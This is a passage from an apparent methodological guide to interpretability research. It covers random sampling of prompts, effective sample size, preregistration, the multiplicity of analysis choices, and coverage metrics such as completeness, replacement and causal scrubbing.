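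Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, so a standard way to approximate the effective sample size is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 templates, 20 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 400 prompts give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The interval around 25% then widens to about 17% to 35%. Adding templates would narrow the interval more than adding names to the existing templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters is unreliable in small samples.

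A researcher may also find no cases. Medical researchers then use the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30 patients. If an event never occurs in n observations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. With 300 prompts and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, because the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 prompts were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish would be 5%.

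### A search through Wikipedia

Patel and colleagues also tried their method on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated the annotated graphs for signs of interesting computation, such as a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs, read those themselves, and found two interesting.

One of them came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active even though the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had anticipated the river. Finding a lead like this among 1,000 graphs is useful.

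Two of the ten graphs that GPT-5.4 picked as its favourites were interesting. The researchers didn't read the other 990, so the total number of interesting graphs could be anywhere from 2 to 992, and neither two out of ten nor two out of 1,000 is a reliable estimate of how common they are.

The 1,000 passages were not a random sample of Wikipedia either. The researchers found many of the articles by searching for topics such as jazz and the Cold War. They kept only passages where the model's most probable next word was correct, had a probability of at most 80%, and was not a word like "the". Only a few percent of candidate passages passed. These rules are reasonable for a search because they remove graphs unlikely to be worth reading, but they make it hard to describe the population the passages represent.

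To estimate how many of the 990 unread graphs are interesting, the researchers could draw 100 of them at random and read them without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings. If none of the 100 was interesting, the rule of three would give a 95% confidence upper limit of about 3%, or roughly 30 of the 990.

### Fixing eligibility before the search

Researchers often have good reasons to exclude prompts, but they can also adjust the exclusions until the result looks clean. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tests for interpretability methods that guide interventions, shows how to prevent this. In one test, a method must identify which attention heads help Qwen2.5-7B copy a value from earlier in the text. The model reads pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green", later sees "B" again, and should prefer "blue" to the other two colours.

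The first version of the test required the model to choose the right value at least 95% of the time. It did so 92.97% of the time, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any attention or intervention results. In the second version, an individual prompt counted only if the model preferred the right value and gave it a probability at least four times the average of the two alternatives. He fixed this rule before searching for heads.

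Erramilli assigned 3,072 new prompts to separate banks before scoring them, and 2,612 (85%) were eligible. He then selected 1,536 of these in an order that didn't depend on the model's scores. He used different banks to find candidate heads, choose among them, confirm the choice and run the final tests. On 256 confirmation prompts, ablating the eight chosen heads reduced the model's preference for the right value by 3.45 points on average, compared with 0.17 for similar control heads.

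The eligibility rule still limits the claim. When the model could produce any word instead of choosing among three, it gave the right value on only 24.45% of the unfiltered prompts. Even if all of those prompts were eligible, the model produced something else on at least 71% of the eligible prompts. So Erramilli claims only that these heads support the distinction between the three values when the model already makes it clearly. The results don't show how the model copies values in ordinary use. He reports both percentages, so readers can judge this limit.

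Eligibility rules can exclude far more than 15%. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied 926 failures by small models on four standard benchmarks, three of which they sampled at random. To analyse a failure, they needed to find the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model to the right answer. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 41% of failures qualified, about 196 in all. The method was informative for some of these but not others. A success rate among the 196 would be weak evidence about the other 730, many of which probably weren't caused by a single token.

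### Sampling and labelling in CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. In their main evaluation, they used the same 4,714 prompts for every model, so nobody could choose prompts to suit a particular one. About 91% of the prompts came from WildChat, and the rest came from collections involving tools or special instructions. They excluded prompts shorter than 400 characters or longer than 8,000.

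The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question that defines it. An agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers for each edit, and uses the same question to measure how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

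Examples like this are persuasive, so it matters how the researchers present them. The paper shows four more and labels them "hand-selected". In their blog summary, Karvonen and colleagues call them "hand-picked" and also link to 20 randomly selected investigations, so readers can compare the best cases with ordinary ones.

They also report how many cases remained at each stage. For Gemma 3 27B, the 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims about the effects of particular edits. Selecting claims with a concrete cause, and balancing true and false ones, left 1,637. Further checks, for reproducibility and for edits that changed several things at once, reduced that to 1,294. These filters favour behaviour with a simple explanation, so the final set can't show how often a model's behaviour has one.

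Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools for reading a model's activations, including the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used on Claude Opus 4.6. All three had helped researchers find behaviours trained into a model. In this test, another model had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same without the filters. These results show that a tool's past successes are a poor predictor of how it will perform on a broader set of cases. They don't refute the earlier successes, because a trained-in quirk may leave more obvious traces than ordinary behaviour does.

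### Cost and dull prompts

Annotating 400 attribution graphs by hand would take 400 to 800 hours, at one to two hours each. The automated method that Patel and colleagues used costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one, so 400 graphs would cost between $20 and $240. The more thorough form of CHIVE costs about $1.90 per investigation. At these prices, few interpretability researchers need to work with samples as small as those political scientists use.

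Automatic annotation takes little effort, but it doesn't help if it misses the mechanism. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, where earlier work had found separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and its last digit. Only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism, and most just named digits or symbols. Yet the groups did well on automatic tests of interpretability. Given a group's description, a model could pick the matching feature from ten options 87% of the time. A sensible compromise is to annotate every graph automatically and have people read a random subset, even if they can manage only 40.

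Another complaint is that most random prompts are dull. This is partly true, and researchers looking for new mechanisms should keep searching for striking prompts. But ordinary conversations do offer things to investigate, since CHIVE produced 1,408 investigations from fewer than 5,000 prompts. If a mechanism applies only to two-step questions, researchers can also define the population as those questions and draw from it. A claim about how a model usually works has to cover dull prompts too.

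### Rare dangerous behaviour

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare events. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Taking one answer per prompt can also hide a risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

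Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling. They steer the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by

(its probability in the original model) / (its probability in the altered model).

Suppose 20 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 400 times as likely there as in the original. The estimated rate in the original is 20 × (1/400) / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no altered model because they repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

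These methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a harmful answer. They don't replace sampling prompts, because even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found. They also don't explain the behaviour. To study its causes, investigators can collect incidents by any means and then draw at random from the collection. If a company has 300 incidents and time to study 40, it can estimate what share of the 300 one mechanism accounts for by studying a random 40, but not by studying the 40 with the clearest graphs.

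### Judges who know what they hope to find

A random sample doesn't help much if the person scoring it wants the mechanism to appear. Medical trials suggest how large this problem can be. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares trials in which the assessors knew who had received the treatment with trials in which they didn't. For yes/no outcomes that required judgement, the odds ratios in the unblinded trials were 0.64 times those in the blinded ones, meaning the unblinded trials exaggerated the treatment's effect. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.43 to 0.96. Across objective and subjective outcomes combined, blinding made almost no difference.

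Whether a graph gives "satisfying insight" is a matter of judgement, so where possible researchers should use outcomes that aren't, such as whether the model answers "Sacramento". When they have to rely on judgement, they can withhold information from the judge. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses CHIVE on two new sets of 2,000 prompts, one model describes each edit without being shown its effect.

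GPT-5 mini was not blind in the capitals study, because it was given the prompt and could have inferred from it that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions told it to take group names from the feature descriptions, but it may not always have done so. Patel and colleagues could check by giving it the features from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Oakland. If it still named a group "Texas", the name came from the features, but if it named one "California", it probably inferred the name from the prompt.

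People can check an automated judge in a similar way. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts reviewed 135 items for each of the judge's scores, 15 from each of nine models. A program with a fixed seed drew the items across the full range of the judge's ratings, and the experts did not see the ratings or the model names. According to the paper, this sample measures the judge's reliability on a deliberate mixture of clear and borderline cases, so the agreement rate could differ on the benchmark as a whole.

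## Fixing hypotheses and analyses in advance

Even with a random sample of prompts, a researcher can choose the ablation, metric and exclusions after seeing which ones give the clearest result. Preregistration prevents this by fixing these choices in a dated record beforehand. Psychologists adopted it after a large project repeated 100 published studies and found statistically significant results in only 36, compared with 97 of the originals. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI models should also preregister, and most of the argument applies to interpretability.

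### What a plan would fix

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which make the model less likely to predict the repeated name, have the same effect in new sentences. The following hypothetical plan would settle the main choices in advance.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, with the exact version of the weights |
| Prompts | 400 sentences, 20 from each of 20 listed templates, half in each name order |
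| Components | The four heads, by layer and number |
| Intervention | Replace their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Measure | Fall in the margin between the right name and the wrong one |
| Threshold | A fall of at least 1 point, and larger than for 95 of 100 random sets of four heads |
| Exclusions | None, so sentences that the model gets wrong stay in |

The threshold matters most when the result is disappointing. If the margin falls by only 0.3 points, a researcher without a threshold can write that the heads "contribute to" the behaviour, while one who set a higher threshold has to report that the prediction failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits numerical thresholds set in advance with three of the project's most useful results. One was the finding that a popular fast estimate of which components matter could run opposite to their measured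 effects late in training.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers also report the pilot history, which is how many prompt wordings and models they tried before writing the plan. Trying fifteen wordings first is legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the registered wording may be the one that happened to work. A plan can also branch. For example, the researcher might plan to switch to an easier set of prompts if the model gets fewer than 20% of pilot prompts right, as long as the plan already includes the easier set.

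### What the record proves

A plan helps readers only if they can trust its date. In *Comparing dream to reality*, a 2021 study of preregistration in psychology, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues required a plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify and stored by a third party. Interpretability researchers often save plans as commits instead, which are saved versions of a set of files in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code.

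| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry entry | The plan existed in this form on this date, according to an outside body | Whether the researcher had already run the experiment |
| Tagged public commit | The plan's exact text, and its date if the host or an outside copy confirms it | The date otherwise, since Git takes it from the researcher's own computer, and the owner can move a tag or delete the repository |
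| Private commit | Nothing to outsiders until the researcher releases it, and then only a sequence of versions | Whether the researcher rebuilt that sequence afterwards |

The Center for Open Science runs the best-known general registry. Researchers can update a plan there, but the registry time-stamps updates and highlights every change, according to its glossary, *OSF Dictionary*. Researchers worried about rivals can keep an entry private for up to four years, according to the Center's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*. They therefore have little reason to rely on a private commit, as Erramilli did for ObserverBench.

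Binney and colleagues (2025) rank a registry entry as the lightest form of preregistration and a Registered Report as the strongest. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find. This agreement also addresses the problem of failures going unpublished, which a registry entry's time stamp cannot do.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

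In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the analysis choices matter when the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (choosing a name) stay the same. Mahale was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is of little use for this if a second competent analyst would describe the system differently.

Mahale planned 18,480 specifications, one for every combination of options across seven choices. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is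 (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, yield different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that give a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten specifications give "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90, or 60%.

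In Mahale's study it was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%, so two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15.

Different circuits might still do the same job, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

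Mahale then calculated the flip rate among specifications that shared one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options planned | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Search objective | 7 | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Source of altered prompts | 4 | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
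| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Random seed for sampling prompts | 5 | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

The metric matters far more than anything else in the table, but most of the disagreement between analysts would remain even if they all used the same one. The small effect of the prompt variant is weak evidence that wording is unimportant, because Mahale tried only two variants, and Rai, Geva and Yao found that circuits for this task often fail on other wordings. The seed result is more useful because it implies that drawing more sentences from the same source would do almost nothing to make analysts agree.

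The 73.2% flip rate needs some discounting because circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, is part of the claim. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%, still above the plan's 20% limit. The rate also weights every specification equally, but two analysts would probably start from similar defaults and agree more often. One metric accounted for 52% of the surviving specifications, because the others usually yielded no circuit.

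The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The results also don't show that the 26 heads found by Wang and colleagues are wrong, because circuits can share heads while differing in most of their connections.

Mahale set the thresholds on 6 August 2026, tagged the plan in a public repository before the main run, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. The paper is dated 12 August. One of the three predictions failed. Another, that the claims would disagree more than the circuits' behaviour did by at least 10 percentage points, succeeded overall with a gap of 33 points, but the gap was below 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported both results. They show a limit of preregistration, which stops a researcher from picking the analysis that looks best but doesn't ensure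 that the planned analysis is a good one.

### Findings that held on only one dataset

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, preregistered a large set of interventions on Mamba models. They studied units that respond strongly to boundaries, such as line breaks and the start of a text, and predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, and they reported that the prediction had failed.

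Jiang and Zhang ran their main experiments on Wikipedia articles, then repeated 102 of the measurements on a mixture of code, web pages and books, keeping the same units. The main effects held up, but three other findings did not, so they reclassified those as facts about the Wikipedia dataset. In one of them, intervening on the line-break units changed the models' prediction error at line breaks by amounts that ranged from +0.58 in one model to −0.58 in another. On the mixed text, no model's error changed by more than 0.04. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Wikipedia uses line breaks consistently, while line breaks in code or poetry mean many different things.

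The result in the paper's title comes from a comparison that Jiang and Zhang added during revision and label post hoc. In the larger Mamba-2 model, a second set of 254 heads that shared only 13 with the first had at least as large an effect on predictions near the start of a text. The result may well be right, since they found a similar effect in a smaller model, but it needs a preregistered replication more than the planned results do. The paper does not link to its registration, so readers have to trust its account of what was planned and when.

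Labeling how each analysis was planned takes almost no effort. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or post hoc with a rule written down before the result. The last category is useful because researchers often have good ideas halfway through a study and can still commit to how they will interpret the next result.

### Why readers can't catch cherry-picking later

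Preregistration would matter less if readers could spot selection in the finished work. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this on a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. An example is "with €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Many such changes may work for the same person. A provider is cherry-picking if it claims to report the simplest one but hides "if you had been a man" and reports something more complicated.

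In one simulation, a provider claimed to choose whichever explanation changed the fewest features, but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code and checked the first ten cases found nothing wrong. Checking the first 100 exposed eight cases that broke this rule. An auditor who picked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

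Quality scores were little help either. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of searches, each with one that could change any feature and one that could not change sensitive features. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search found simpler explanations on average, because the search method stops at the first answer that works. Variation between random seeds was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking.

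Whatever the method, rerunning a provider's code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the stated explanation, but not whether the provider tried and dropped other procedures. Similarly, code that reproduces a circuit diagram exactly may include no record of the 49 other prompts that gave no result.

Hinns and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance, including a declared list of random seeds and a fixed way of combining results across them. For an attribution graph, the equivalent would be a list of prompts and a rule for choosing which graph to display, such as picking the one with the median score.

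### How often researchers follow their plans

Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two followed the plan on every point checked, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose. Some deviations were trivial, such as testing 81 children instead of 80. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and either kind of change can introduce selection on the result.

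In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues found that only 15 of 92 published studies followed their preregistered plans completely, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled data on 6,314 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in the main outcome. Many of the underlying surveys did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 56 such discrepancies in trials on digestive and liver disease and found that 32 favoured a statistically significant result.

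Evidence that preregistration changes results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered group. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't rule out a benefit, but preregistration alone is not enough reason to assume that a study is sound.

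Interpretability researchers should find it easier to keep to a plan. Claesen and colleagues often struggled to compare plans with papers because both were vague. van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 studies and found that more detailed templates usually produced plans that someone else could carry out. An interpretability plan can go further and be the code, including the prompts, thresholds and exclusions. Readers can then find any later change by comparing the planned code with the final version.

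### Objections

Vaccaro argues that researchers who preregister can still explore as much as they like, as long as they label the exploration and test what they find separately. This answers the most common worry about preregistration, which is that it stifles discovery because nobody can register a hypothesis about a mechanism they have not yet imagined. The answer is convincing for interpretability, where the separate test may take only an afternoon. Registration also makes an unwelcome result more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted that a certain geometric property would be stronger among a Gemma model's active features and found the reverse. Because the decision rule was fixed in advance, readers have less reason to suspect that the author steered the analysis towards a surprising result.

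Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro's example is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from below zero to above 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 in typical human studies. A registered study of one combination could have found almost any effect in that range. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of combinations and a rule for summarising them, as Mahale did. Where that is impractical, a researcher can register a few specifications that differ in the choices known to matter most, starting with the metric.

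Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone noticing. Shared code doesn't solve this, because it contains only the version the researcher kept. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but cheap experiments also make it easier to run independent tests on new prompts, and for an open model a good independent test is worth more than a preregistered plan.

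The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. In a drug trial, there are no results until patients are treated, but anyone can query an open model at any time. Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and the risk of getting caught, but concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie.

Randomly sampling the test prompts is a better defence. The plan can define the prompt population and take the sampling seed from a public random number published after the registration date, such as the next day's lottery result, so the researcher can't know in advance which prompts the test will use. Earlier experiments on the same population don't bias the test, because a mechanism that keeps appearing on fresh random prompts is common in that population. A researcher could still register twenty such plans and publish only the one that worked, but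 readers can count the plans if they are in a public registry.

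## Measuring how much an explanation covers

A mechanism that appears on most random prompts may still account for only a small part of what the model computes on each one. Researchers call the amount they have explained coverage, but they use the word for three different quantities:

prompt coverage = (prompts on which the explanation holds) / (prompts sampled)

computation coverage = (influence on the output that passes through explained parts) / (total influence on the output)

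component coverage = (components with a stated role) / (all components)

Prompt coverage describes a population of prompts and has a sampling error like any other proportion. Computation coverage describes a single prompt, and component coverage describes the model.

In this invented example, a model has 1,000 components. One researcher uses a circuit of 20 components to explain how the model answers questions about state capitals. Another labels 900 components one at a time. Both count a prompt as explained if the components they understand account for at least half of the influence on the output.

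| | Capital circuit | Catalogue of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt coverage, 400 random chatbot messages | 4/400 = 1% | 120/400 = 30% |
| Computation coverage, the Dallas prompt | 75% | 40% |
| Component coverage | 20/1,000 = 2% | 900/1,000 = 90% |

The catalogue covers 45 times as many components but explains the Dallas prompt less well, because the 100 unlabelled components account for most of the model's output on that prompt.

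The share of a model that an explanation covers can also depend heavily on which components are counted. The name circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. If the model's 36,864 neurons are counted too, the share falls to 0.07%.

A small share of a model's connections can reproduce a large share of its output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models on thousands of short Wikipedia passages, keeping only the connections that seemed to matter most on each passage. About 0.1% of the connections recovered the most likely next token. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, and recovering much more took roughly ten times as many connections. On a 100-token prompt, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million connections, so a researcher explaining only 0.1% of them would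 still have about 5,000 to describe.

### Scoring an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues measure computation coverage with two scores. Both start from a matrix A of the connections in an attribution graph. They take the absolute strength of each connection and scale these strengths so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Each entry of A is therefore the share of one node's input that comes directly from another node.

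To include indirect influence, they add up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I.

Here A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the total strength of all paths from one node to another.

Error nodes, the corrections for what the features miss, have outputs but no inputs. Anyone who traces influence back from the output therefore ends at either a token in the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes all the way back to the prompt:

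replacement = Σ B(output, token), summed over the prompt's tokens.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node, it takes the share c of the node's input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares using the node's influence on the output, w, as the weight:

completeness = Σ wc / Σ w.

Suppose a token activates a feature, which activates a second feature, which promotes the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 80%, but replacement is 0.8³, or 51%, because it counts only the influence that travels from the token to the output through all three steps.

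Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for an 18-layer research model, using two kinds of network to replace its neurons. A feature can write to every later layer in a cross-layer transcoder, the design they also used for Haiku, but only to its own layer in a per-layer transcoder.

| Stand-in network, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
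| Per-layer transcoder | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Each of these numbers describes a single graph and is not an average. The prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", comes from a set that the researchers curated while developing the method. They plot averages over 260 passages in a separate chart, where switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also brought the largest improvement. The comparison also covers graphs built from the model's own neurons, but the table of examples has no row for them.

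The two transcoders do almost equally well at each step, so most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

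A shorter path is easier to read but may leave out steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model uses such a chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. The cross-layer graph would then be less accurate than the per-layer graph despite its better score.

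Taking absolute values can also hide a failure. Suppose explained features contribute +10 and −10 to an output and an error node contributes +2. The features supply 20/22 of the absolute input, or 91%, but they cancel out, so the whole net effect comes from the error. Neither score measures how the model decides where to attend, so the graph for the multiple-choice question could score well and still omit the crucial step.

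A harder test is to remove the error nodes and replace the neurons with the features. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the research model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the research model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't cover easy predictions or the model's mistakes.

Reconstruction error also depends on which activations are being reconstructed. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes features trained on a model's average activations over a whole conversational turn. On held-out turns, it reports an error of 0.097 for those averages, on a scale where always predicting zero would score 1. For activations on individual tokens, the same features had an error of 1.799, which is worse than always predicting zero.

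### The scored graph and the published figure

Pruning lowers the scores because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. They show how much pruning lowers the scores for one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym.

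| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers say they can generally remove about nine in ten nodes while reducing completeness by only 20%. That tradeoff helps readers, but the diagrams in the case studies show only a handful of supernodes from the pruned graph, and the researchers "intentionally do not measure the sufficiency of these subgraphs". They explain that the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise an arithmetic problem.

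This is a sensible way to draw a figure, but the score applies to the original graph rather than the diagram used to explain it. A diagram with six boxes might come from a graph with a completeness of 0.70, but the six boxes alone could account for much less, and nobody has calculated how much.

Researchers can score the simplified version. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses versions of both scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. These versions count only features in a labelled group. Completeness becomes the weighted share of inputs that come from grouped features, and replacement becomes the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through them. Researchers could report both numbers under each diagram in a case study. However, a grouped feature counts towards the scores even if the group's name is wrong.

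### Causal scrubbing

Researchers tried to score whole explanations before attribution graphs existed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) requires the researcher to state a hypothesis about exactly which information each part of a model uses. An algorithm then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

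Suppose the hypothesis is that one component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be interchangeable for that component, so the algorithm can replace the component's activation on one with its activation on the other. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the algorithm can take its activation from any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps at once.

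Redwood Research tested the method on two small transformers. One classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and the researchers' hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88% of its performance. The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest because it allowed the most swaps. The other model used induction, the mechanism that completes "Mr D" with "urs" after an earlier "Mr Dursley". The usual account of induction recovered only 35% of performance. Adding several other routes for information raised this to 86%.

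The percentages are hard to interpret, and one of the researchers later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to read them. The parentheses model had a loss, or average prediction error, of 0.0003. The scale sets 0% at the model's loss on randomly shuffled labels, so a hypothesis that recovers 88% still leaves a loss hundreds of times higher than the original.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method can't distinguish which one a component detects. Leaving out components that work against a behaviour can make an incomplete explanation look complete. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters and depends on its entire input scores 100% without explaining anything, because it permits no meaningful swaps.

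### Proofs that cover every input

A proof about all inputs gives complete prompt coverage. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and measure the models' average accuracy, which was 99.92%.

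They then looked for proofs that needed less computation, based on how the models work. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can use this to avoid checking every input, but it has to assume the worst case for anything left unexplained.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
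| Split the model into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the guarantee differs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, credits this approach with testing accuracy and simplicity together. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

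A low bound doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is poor. Removing one step from the argument in the last row halved the guarantee to 34.9%, although the researchers understood the model just as well as before. Small unexplained errors are a harder problem. If a researcher doesn't know how the errors in different components combine, the proof must allow for the worst combination, and the bound can quickly become useless. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge, and it arose in models with one layer and one attention head. Compact proofs also require an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for answering a request for medical advice.

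### Comparing a circuit with random ones

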